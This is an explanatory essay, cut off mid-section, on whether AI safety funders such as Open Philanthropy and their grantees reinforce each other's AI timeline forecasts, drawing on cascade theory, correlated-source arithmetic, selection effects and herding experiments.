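# Do AI Safety Funders and Their Grantees Reinforce Each Other's AI Timelines?

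## The claimed loop between AI funders' forecasts and grantees' warnings

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when a stated level of artificial intelligence will arrive. Some foundations that fund AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI from doing great harm, also write or commission timelines. Some observers suspect a loop in which grantees repeat their funder's forecast as a reason for urgency, and the funder then takes that urgency as fresh evidence for the forecast.

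Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a member of its staff, wrote the "Bio Anchors" report, whose median date for AI that would transform the world was 2050. One of Open Philanthropy's grantees, the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, has introduced Cotra on its podcast as "very influential in AI circles", in part for her work on timelines. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry for February 2025 records $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to 80,000 Hours for marketing and advertising. Two months later, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would concentrate on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well. Suppose, for example, that 80,000 Hours took its sense of urgency from Cotra, and that Open Philanthropy's staff then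 read the announcement as a sign that careful people elsewhere were getting worried. They would be mistaking the influence of their own organisation's forecast for independent support.

The grant, the report and the announcement are on record. The two suppositions are conjecture, and the dates fit them badly, since a median of 2050 is a poor reason to hurry in 2025. (Cotra had shortened the estimate in 2022, which helps the story a little.)

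The academic paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes a similar but broader claim, that "mutually reinforcing community-building and knowledge production practices" sustain the AI safety community. It treats AI forecasting as one of four places where this happens. Because its method is to describe a culture, it can show that people share forums, funders and ideas, but not that one person changed their timeline because of another's.

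### What the dates are dates for

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, set out its preferred term early. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. A more detailed definition offered three ways to qualify:

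- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition.

Open Philanthropy meant the historical comparison literally. Coefficient Giving's short note *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* distinguishes the term from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

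Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Karnofsky considered it the more demanding standard, because an AI system could transform science while remaining worse than people at much else. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term because experts use it "in such different ways". A funder and a grantee who both predict AGI by "2035" may therefore have different events in mind and not actually agree.

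A single year also leaves out most of the information in a timeline forecast. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, while Cotra's median of 2050 meant a 50% chance by that year. One person could consistently hold both views. People tend to quote the median, but Open Philanthropy made AI such a high priority because of the early part of the distribution. Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% view, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

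### Why the date matters to funders and grantees

A funder with a limited fortune has to decide how fast to spend it. Money spent now pays for research that will be ready if AGI comes soon. Money invested grows, and pays for more research if AGI comes late. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Their imaginary funder looks for the spending schedule that maximises

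∫ p(t) × s(t) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and s(t) is the probability that it goes well if it arrives then. The first term is simply the funder's AI timeline. Spending raises the second by building up research and influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns, and a discount rate allows for other catastrophes that might make the work useless.

When Cook and Corlouer assumed that making AGI safe is moderately difficult, the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 was about 30% of the endowment a year with a median AGI arrival in 2030, 12% with a median in 2040 and 10% with a median in 2050. Of the $4 billion their model starts with, 30% is $1.2 billion a year and 10% is $400 million. If the problem is hard, the best rates range more widely, from about 35% to about 5%.

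Cook and Corlouer stress that their inputs are guesses, and another model of the same trade-off gives spending rates that can differ from theirs tenfold. That model, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, supports no research spending when AGI within the decade is very unlikely, and about 3% a year when the median date is within a few decades. In both models, though, a nearer date means faster spending, so a funder who has the date wrong will misjudge the budget.

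Timelines also affect which work is most worth funding. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that building up an AI safety community in China is worth more if timelines are long, because it will take years, while detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most if timelines are short. It adds that much work is valuable either way. Where that is true, an error in the forecast matters less.

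Grantees have another stake in timelines. A careers organisation asks people to change jobs, and a campaign asks for money and attention; both have a stronger case if little time remains. An urgency claim is a public statement that little time remains, used to ask for money, staff or action. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the case for its change of strategy depends partly on timelines when it listed different expectations about them among the reasons someone might disagree. A near date does not always help advocacy, however. *Enough about AI timelines* is an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. One participant in the discussion of the essay argued that timelines are a poor way to persuade either elites or the public, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast.

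### The main funders and forecasters

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had begun supporting AI safety in 2015 and that, with Tuna and Moskovitz, it had given over $4 billion across all causes. Other AI safety funding comes through smaller organizations such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. The FTX Future Fund was briefly a large source in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

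Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote several of the best-known early timelines. Among the outside forecasters, Epoch AI gathers data on computing power and AI capabilities, the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. People move between these organizations and the funders. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, now works on risk assessment at METR. Opinions can spread through these moves as easily as through grants or citations, and their spread is harder to trace.

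### Four links

The claimed loop breaks into four links:

1. A funder produces a forecast or pays for one.
2. Grantees cite it.
3. The funder reads the grantees' urgency as evidence.
4. The funder's beliefs or spending move further in the same direction.

The loop needs all four. If grantees do not influence funders in turn, influence runs only from funder to grantee, which is a less serious charge and ordinary in philanthropy.

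Funders do produce forecasts. Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of key writings includes five reports by three of its staff under the heading "AI timelines". On the same page, the organisation denies having an "institutional view" and says that staff and grantees often disagree. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also pays outside forecasters. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 post by its president, Emily Oehlsen, reports a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years. A grant of that size creates a tie between them, but we can't infer from it what dates Epoch AI will publish.

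The loop requires deference, which means adopting someone else's estimate because one trusts that person, without checking the argument. Citations are easy to count but are a poor measure of deference, since people can cite an estimate without deferring to it, or defer without citing anyone. A reader who repeats Cotra's date of 2050 because Cotra seems careful has deferred, but one who works through Cotra's assumptions and arrives at 2050 has not. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quote timelines have formed their own, and that all the quoted timelines might come from about ten people. One reply to Clarke added that people may defer without knowing it. Someone who hears a date together with technical reasons may believe they were persuaded by the reasons when they were in fact persuaded by their trust in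 the speaker.

Funders can also share AI timelines with researchers before awarding a grant. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* told prospective applicants that many AI researchers and developers now expected human-level AI within a decade. But its staff have sometimes withheld their views from grantees. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, a researcher recalled asking an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion while working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on the funder's money. The staff member declined to give one so that grantees would not fit their views to the funder's. The researcher thought there had been "a lot of deference" to Open Philanthropy, and attributed it more to the organisation's reputation for good thinking than to its money.

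Grantees' influence on funders is the least visible part of the loop. In the 2026 post, Oehlsen gives as one reason for urgency that "many experts have updated" towards earlier dates. If a large share of those experts depend on Coefficient Giving's grants for their living, or took their dates from its reports, then the funder is double counting, because it is treating repetitions of its own estimate as independent evidence. If the experts reached their views separately, Oehlsen is right to give them weight.

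As for the last link in the loop, Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is expected to rise from $168 million in 2024 to $1 billion or more in 2026. But spending is only a loose guide to what a funder believes about timelines. Oehlsen also wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors, which would be a reason to grow whatever the timelines.

### Common cause, selection and the direction of the loop

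Funders and grantees could come to agree without any loop if both respond to the same outside evidence, an explanation called common cause. Oehlsen attributes her shorter timelines largely to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and her daily use of AI. A grantee with no connection to Coefficient Giving could have had the same kinds of evidence. Common cause needs no hidden mechanism, and both it and the loop predict that the timelines of the funder and its grantees, considered alone, will move together.

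The other rival explanation is selection, in which funders back people who already agree with them. Agreement among grantees then rises without anyone changing their mind. Coefficient Giving's grantmaking gives it many opportunities to select this way. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by its staff, describes renewing the grants of past recipients, reshaping incoming proposals, and creating new grantees to suit the funder's strategy. Pressure to conform is weaker where a grantee has other income, and according to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. But selection does not depend on pressure, and works just as well on people who would say the same thing unpaid. Yudkowsky suspects a mixture of selection and researchers knowing "where their bread is buttered", but does not estimate how much each contributes.

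These explanations can all be partly true. Selection can also produce some of the loop's effect. If a funder picks people for their short timelines and later counts those timelines as evidence, it has double counted, even if no grantee ever deferred to it.

A date for transformative AI that funders and grantees have repeated to each other may still be right, but their agreement is not good evidence that it is. The loop leads people to hold the date with more confidence than the evidence supports and to give it up too slowly when new evidence comes in.

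A loop could also make timelines longer. Yudkowsky complains that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long. He believes that a median timeline of about 30 years controlled its funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that people who wanted grants had to address that view. If he is right, the same loop that might now exaggerate urgency once suppressed it. The loop alone is therefore no reason to move one's own forecast later rather than earlier.

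### Evidence that bears on each link

Grant records, staff publications and acknowledgements show who paid for a forecast. Researchers can investigate whether grantees rely on it by tracing their citations, asking them whom they defer to (Clarke launched a survey to do this), and comparing the AI timelines they gave before and after the forecast appeared. The comparison is stronger evidence than the citations, since an organisation may cite a famous report just to support what it already thought.

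The direct evidence on whether grantees' warnings affect funders' forecasts comes from posts, interviews and grant write-ups in which funders say what changed their minds. This evidence is weak because people tend to underestimate how much they defer to others. Dated forecasts from a funder's staff can add some evidence for the loop if their timelines shorten soon after a burst of warnings from grantees, with no notable advance in AI in between. Budgets show whether the funder then spent more.

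Comparing funders and grantees with people outside their circle can help distinguish a loop from a common cause, such as both groups reacting to the same AI progress. Surveys of AI researchers, prediction platforms, panels of generalist forecasters and bond prices all reflect opinions that safety funders influence less. If those opinions shifted at about the same time and by about as much as the funder's and grantees' did, a common cause explains most of the agreement. It explains little if only the funder and its grantees shifted. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders read the same well-known forecasts. Testing whether the funder selected grantees who already agreed with it requires checking what they said about timelines before their first grant.

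## How one forecast can come to look like many: the theory

In what economists call an information cascade, people choose one after another, and from some point on each of them rationally follows the earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. As a result, they can all end up wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) introduced the idea independently. The people in these models have no desire to conform and gain nothing by agreeing with whoever pays them.

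### Why the third person follows the first two

Suppose people decide one at a time whether to make AI safety their priority, which is the right choice only if transformative AI is near. Before anyone considers any evidence, the probability that it is near is 50%. Each person has a private signal, evidence that nobody else sees, which is right 70% of the time. Each person can also see what earlier people chose, but not why.

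The first person has only their own signal to go on and follows it, so everyone later can infer what it was. The second person makes the same choice if their own signal agrees with it. If their signal disagrees, the two signals cancel, and Banerjee assumes that people in this position follow their own. The second choice therefore also reveals the signal behind it.

Now suppose the first two people both say yes. The third person then knows of two signals in favour. If their own signal is against, it cancels one of those, and the remaining one still gives yes a 70% chance of being right. The third person therefore says yes whatever their own signal is. The fourth person learns nothing from that choice, so they are in the same position and also say yes, as does everyone after them.

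If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third starts afresh. The first two are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and disagree with probability 0.42. Agreement starts a cascade, so each pair that starts afresh has a 0.58 probability of beginning one, and about 16% of cascades (0.09/0.58) are wrong. Cascades also tend to start early, since the chance that ten people choose without starting one is 0.42⁵, or a little over 1%.

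In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The third person then can't be sure that the second had a favourable signal, and the share of wrong cascades rises to about 25% when signals are 70% accurate. Under either rule, people are wrong less often than the 30% of the time they would be if they decided alone. But if 100 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would almost never be wrong, and a cascade leaves nearly all of that information unused.

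Banerjee gives a more extreme case. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine have private signals that B is better, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second person's signal cancels the first, general opinion breaks the tie, and all hundred eat at A. If the second person had followed their own signal regardless, the other 98 would have gone to B.

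A respected first mover makes the group less accurate. If the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second person defers to the first, and so does everyone after. The whole group is then right 71% of the time, whereas people with equally accurate signals who followed Banerjee's rule would have been right 84% of the time. A funder that is known for careful thinking and publishes early could have this effect on a field even if its forecast is only slightly better than other people's.

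The remedy is to hear from the less prominent people first, or from everyone separately. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the later research, mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior. Banerjee shows that a large population can do better if the first several people have to choose without seeing one another's choices. The Open Philanthropy staff member who refused to give a grantee an opinion was applying the same principle.

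### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of two thousand people is based on the same evidence as a cascade of two. In the example above, someone who understands this should put the chance that the crowd is right at 84%, however long the line gets.

If public evidence then arrives that is as reliable as one private signal and points the other way, it cancels one of the two signals that started the cascade. The next person whose own signal goes against the crowd is torn again and follows that signal, which gives the people behind new information. If people who are torn toss a coin instead, even a public signal slightly weaker than a private one is enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a line of 1,000 people, whose signals are 75% accurate, ends in the right cascade. It does so 81% of the time without public signals, 86% with one on average, and 98% with ten.

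A new AI system that anyone can try is public evidence of this kind. So if opinion about timelines were in a cascade, a striking or disappointing release could change many people's behaviour at once. By contrast, when people enforce conformity by punishing dissenters, it becomes harder to break as more people join.

### Dates are harder to herd than decisions

The people in these models choose between two options, but a timeline covers a range of dates. Banerjee describes a variant in which each person receives a noisy reading of an unknown number, sees the earlier guesses and announces a best guess. In this variant, herding disappears and the guesses converge on the truth. Any change in a person's evidence moves their guess a little, so later people can always infer the evidence from the guess and use it. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most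 models with a continuous range of choices.

So the cascade model is a poor explanation of why two organisations publish similar medians. It better explains decisions with only a few options, such as whether to fund a field, change careers, or reorganise a charity around AGI. A person can privately move their forecast from 2045 to 2041 and still make the same yes-or-no choice as everyone else, so observers can't tell from the choice that the forecast changed.

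Forecasters also publish their reasons, which people in the basic model cannot do. If everyone could see everyone else's signals, the group would eventually settle on the right answer. A long report that lays out its assumptions comes close to revealing the signals behind its forecast, but only to readers who work through it rather than defer to its date.

The convergence of numerical guesses also depends on people knowing which earlier guesses went into each later one. Someone who doesn't know that will count the same evidence more than once, a mistake separate from the cascade. The members of a rational cascade are only 84% confident, but an onlooker who mistakes ten of them for independent witnesses, each with a signal that is right 70% of the time, will be more than 99.9% confident.

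### Counting one report four times

Odds make the arithmetic of double counting easy to follow. Suppose a funder puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A new report then argues that it will arrive by that date. The funder judges that such a report was twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. The report therefore doubles the funder's odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

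Three grantees now repeat the report's conclusion in their own publications. The funder does not notice that they got it from the report, and treats each publication as new evidence as strong as the report. The funder's odds become 0.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, a probability of 80%, although the evidence still supports only 33%.

Repetition can be some evidence for a report if grantees would have been less likely to endorse it had it been wrong. An endorsement adds nothing if it comes from a grantee who endorses four in five reports, whether they are sound or not. A grantee who would endorse a sound report 80% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time has done some checking, and that endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4/3. Endorsements from three such grantees, checking separately, would justify raising one's confidence that the report is sound from 33% to 54%.

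Philosophers dispute whether a completely dependent opinion can add weight. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide between them, but rejects the general rule that non-independent opinions are worthless. For example, a grantee who copies a forecast may have chosen carefully whom to copy. That would justify going somewhat above 33%, though hardly to 80%.

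Most forecasters are neither copies of one another nor complete strangers. Suppose that n of them are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. If each forecast has error variance σ², the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n−1)r)/n. The average of k independent forecasts has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

k = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

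Ten sources with r = 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more hardly helps, because k can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide are "remarkably low". Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same expression for experts who state probabilities. In Kahn's example, the starting chance of an event is 50%, and two slightly overconfident experts put it at 70% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the two opinions reinforce each other, and the combined probability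 is 88%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the combined probability is 76%, a compromise between the two. Kahn also ran simulations with up to ten experts to score a method that always assumes independence. It did as well as any when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose.

In the formula, r is the correlation between forecasters' errors, which agreement alone doesn't reveal. Two excellent forecasters will agree even if their errors are uncorrelated, because both are close to the truth. Nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, so nobody can calculate r from published medians. Judging it requires looking at what data, methods and advisers the forecasters share. Their errors can be correlated even if they never influenced each other. A funder and a grantee who have never spoken, but who both extrapolate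 from the same chart, will both be wrong if the chart is misleading.

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) examines experts who exchange information before they report to a decision-maker, and concludes that who talks to whom affects the precision of their combined forecast, even when all of them are unbiased and equally well informed. Suppose a funder and ten grantees start with eleven independent and equally good estimates. Each grantee talks only to the funder and publishes the average of their two estimates. The funder talks to everyone and publishes the average of all eleven. If an outsider then averages the eleven published figures, the funder's original estimate gets 46% of the weight, instead of the 9% it would get if all eleven original estimates counted equally. This happens even though nobody gave the funder's estimate more weight than their own. The outsider's average is only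 about as precise as the average of four independent estimates.

### What happens when the loop runs repeatedly

So far the funder has heard its own forecast back once. A simple equation describes what happens if it keeps listening:

x(t+1) = s + g·x(t)

Here x(t) is how many years earlier the shared estimate has become after t rounds, starting from x(0) = 0. The shift that real evidence justifies is s, and g is the share of the previous round's shift that comes back and is mistaken for new evidence. Suppose progress in AI justifies a shift of two years and g is 0.5. The total shift is 2 years after the first round, then 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and it eventually settles at 4. In general, it settles at s/(1−g) as long as g is below 1. With g = 0.2 the two years become 2.5, and with g = 0.8 they become 10. If g is 1 or more, the estimate keeps getting earlier until something outside the equation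 stops it, such as today's date or a forecaster's judgment.

We can write g = a × b, where a is the share of the funder's shift that grantees adopt and b is the number of years the funder moves for each year its grantees move. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, g is 0.3, and a justified shift of two years grows to about 2.9 years. If either a or b is zero, there is no loop. So even if grantees defer heavily to the funder, this doesn't distort the funder's own estimate if the funder discounts what it hears from them. An outsider who counts the grantees' opinions can still be misled.

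The equation also covers timelines that are too long, for which s is negative, and it gives how fast an error fades. If the evidence behind the two years turns out to be worthless, s falls to zero, but with g = 0.5 the estimate falls gradually, from 4 years to 2, then 1, then half a year, because for a while people still hear their own earlier views repeated back to them as support.

The equation is heavily simplified, since it assumes that everyone shares one estimate and that g is constant. People would probably grow suspicious if dates kept moving without news, and g would fall. The equation still shows how much the size of the effect depends on g. With g = 0.1 there is a loop, but it would turn a ten-year shift into an eleven-year one, which would change few decisions.

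### Selection without persuasion

Suppose the median forecasts of people who could work on AI safety follow a normal distribution centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of 10 years. A funder supports only those whose median is earlier than 2040. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution lies 0.8 standard deviations below the centre, so the grantees' average forecast is 2032, even though nobody has changed their mind. The grantees also appear to agree more than the field does, since the standard deviation of their forecasts is only 6 years.

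Few funders would apply such a crude rule. If 70% of grants go to people on the early side and 30% to people on the late side, the average forecast is about 2037. But the filter doesn't have to be deliberate or come from the funder, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to apply for money to make it safe.

Selection becomes a feedback loop if the funder learns from the people it has picked. If a funder starts with a forecast of 2040, treats its grantees' average forecast as independent evidence, and moves both its own forecast and its cut-off to 2032, its next set of grantees will average about 2026, even though only the funder has changed its mind.

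*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) shows how selection can bias a whole field of honest researchers. Its example is a disagreement among cardiologists in the late 1970s about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeat. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to see whether patients lived longer, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the second group. Morganroth already held his views before the companies got involved. The group's members published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became standard, even among researchers without industry money. A large trial that counted deaths later found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the number of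 deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which corruption is impossible. Twenty researchers compare the company's drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with a treatment that succeeds 50% of the time. They update their beliefs correctly on their own results and their colleagues', but their methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. The company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favor the drug enough. Sometimes a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. The more money the company puts in, the less often the group settles on the better treatment. If all the researchers begin with the same method, the company has nothing to select and the effect disappears.

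An independent funder that rewarded productivity made the bias worse, because company money had produced much of that productivity. It helped only when it ignored the company's trials in deciding whom to support. Something similar could happen in AI safety if smaller donors choose the best-known organisations and those organisations became well known because of the largest funder's money. The fact that a grantee has several funders therefore doesn't show that each judged it independently.

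The comparison with industry fails in at least three ways. First, a drug company profits from one answer whether or not it is true, while a philanthropic funder needs the right date to time its spending. The funder's staff may be personally attached to the importance of their programme, but that is a much weaker incentive than having a product to sell. Second, the company in the simulation never mistakes its researchers' results for independent evidence and never changes its standard. A sincere funder may make that mistake and change its standard too, which allows selection to become a feedback loop and makes philanthropy more vulnerable. Third, doctors could eventually count deaths, and the simulated researchers get new successes and failures in every round. The arrival of transformative AI will not supply a series of test cases, so a field that has settled on a flattering forecasting method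 may go uncorrected for longer.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies something about who moves, when, and in response to what.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | People's decisions are more uniform than their private estimates. They give other people's decisions as their reason. Modest public news reverses many decisions at once. | People act on their own evidence even when it conflicts with what most others have done. |
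| Double counting | The funder grows more confident as more grantees endorse a forecast, without new evidence about AI. Dates keep drifting after the news has stopped. | The funder traces endorsements to their source and counts each source once. |
| Selection | Grantees held early dates before their first grant. Individuals stay put, and the average moves when membership changes. | New grantees resemble the rest of the field, and their dates move after the grant. |
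| Common cause | People without ties to the funder move at the same time and by a similar amount. The moves follow advances in AI, not reports or grants. | The funder and its grantees move while informed outsiders do not. |

The cascade predictions are the easiest to test in a laboratory, where experimenters can hand out the signals themselves. Outside the laboratory, a breaking cascade can look like common cause, since in both cases many people change course soon after a public event. But people leaving a cascade should change their decisions more than the news alone warrants, and more than informed people who were never in it, because they are also returning to private evidence they had set aside.

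Separating selection from influence requires following the same people over time. If a group's average forecast moves from 2040 to 2032 but no continuing member changes their date, turnover accounts for the whole change. Averages from successive surveys cannot show this if the respondents have changed.

When continuing members have changed their forecasts, comparing them with outsiders gives a rough estimate of the feedback, g. Suppose the funder and its long-standing grantees moved their forecasts 8 years earlier, while equally well-informed people outside their circle moved theirs 4 years earlier. If the outsiders' shift is a fair estimate of s, then 8 = 4/(1−g) and g is 0.5. If the outsiders had also moved theirs 8 years, g would be zero. This estimate of g is too low if the outsiders took dates from the funder's reports, and too high if the insiders understood the new evidence sooner.

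## Experiments on herding and a traced citation cascade in medicine

Economists have tested cascades and double counting in laboratories, where the experimenter knows what evidence each person has. A neurologist has traced how one doubtful medical claim gained authority through fifteen years of published papers. None of this work concerns AI, but it shows how people treat repeated evidence when nobody has hidden the repetition. Researchers could also apply the medical study's method to AI timelines.

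### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned Bikhchandani and colleagues' model into a game with two urns. Urn A held two light balls and one dark one, and urn B held one light and two dark. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. One at a time, participants privately saw a ball drawn from that urn and then announced which urn they thought it was. Each ball was put back before the next draw. Participants earned money for guessing correctly, but not for agreeing with each other.

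People guess in turn which urn is being used, each after seeing a ball whose colour indicates the right urn two times in three. If the first two people both announce A, the third should also announce A, even after seeing a dark ball, which suggests the other urn. Cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where it was rational to follow the early announcements. Some cascades were wrong because the first people to guess had drawn the misleading colour. Under the model, about one in five cascades should be wrong when the signals are this reliable.

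In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to what others reported. They observed substantial cascades in that version too. A grantee who believes that a funder prefers a certain answer is in a situation closer to this version than to the original.

However, people herd less readily than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and examined situations where people would have earned more by following others against their own signal. Most of the time they stuck with their own signal. They earned 53% of the possible payoffs, hardly more than if they had chosen at random, though this figure depends on estimates of what each choice was worth. Weizsäcker calculated that the average participant abandoned their own signal only when the odds that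 it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so.

In Anderson and Holt's game, when a third person's ball contradicts the first two announcements, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 that those announcements are right, or slightly less if the first two people might have made a mistake. The average participant is therefore undecided at the point where a cascade begins in the model, so real cascades should start later than in the model and rest on more evidence.

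*The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that Weizsäcker's dataset covers 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, and concludes that we too often neglect what others know. If that holds outside the laboratory, some deference about AI timelines is healthy. But each participant had a signal and could work out how reliable it was. A new employee of an AI safety charity who has never studied timelines has no such signal to overweight, and may defer much more.

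### Estimates that overlap

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested double counting with numerical estimates. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, produced independent and equally reliable estimates. The control group saw all four. The other group saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. The instructions explained this with a diagram, and participants had to calculate some sample reports before they began.

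In one round the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The control group saw those numbers, while the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that computer A's estimate was 12 can double 10.5 and subtract 12 to recover the 9. The original estimates average 7.75, but a participant who averages the second group's four numbers gets 9.88, because that gives A's estimate five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. In the 2013 version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann found a median answer of 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the second group.

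Computer A is like a funder that publishes a forecast and talks to everyone, and the intermediaries are like grantees who combine that forecast with some evidence of their own.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for correcting the overlap completely, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control group. Tripling the payment for accuracy lowered the median only to 0.65, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. Using a statistical model with two types of people, Enke and Zimmermann estimated that about 17% corrected almost fully and 83% ignored most of the overlap, with an average score of 0.79. When groups of eight bought and sold assets worth the unknown number, prices showed as much double counting as individual guesses did, even though the traders learned the true value after each round.

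Participants were much better at correcting for a slant than for an overlap. When intermediaries passed on independent estimates multiplied by 1.5, participants corrected for the inflation almost perfectly. When machines added a known constant to the overlapping averages, participants generally subtracted the constant but still double counted the overlap. Similarly, someone who knows that a grantee's forecasts tend to be early may allow for that and still treat the grantee as independent of its funder.

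Several changes nearly eliminated the error. The median score fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. It fell to 0.09 when participants received instructions to think carefully about what the intermediaries do, and to zero when they received advice to average the computers' own estimates. Most people could do the arithmetic but had not realised they needed to.

Enke and Zimmermann got less encouraging results with newspaper articles. In a study reported in 2013, they asked 284 people to predict Germany's economic growth in 2012. A control group read an article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Others also read an article about a 1.3% forecast by an institute in Halle, which the first article had listed as a contributor to the joint forecast. The median prediction was 0.82% in the control group and 1.1% among those who read both articles. It was still 1.1%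 when a summary pointed out that the Halle institute had taken part in both forecasts, so knowing about the overlap was not enough to make readers allow for it. AI forecasts are more like the newspaper articles than the computers, since readers can rarely calculate what each source contributed.

In all these experiments information travels in one direction. Nobody reports back to computer A, so the experiments test whether a listener double counts, but not whether the double counting grows when information travels in a loop. The participants also had no grant or reputation at stake. A funder's staff have more time than the five minutes participants were allowed for each container, and they can ask a grantee where a date came from. But the participants had a diagram of who had talked to whom, which readers of AI forecasts don't get.

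### How a claim about muscle disease gained authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, drew such a diagram for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical literature up to October 2007 and found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations about it among them. He classified each paper by whether it contained experimental data on the claim, and each citation by whether it was supportive. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

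Ten papers reported relevant data. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably described mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres, but these laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 of the 35 patients they examined and five or fewer in each of the other seven.

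Greenberg grouped the distortions he found under three headings.

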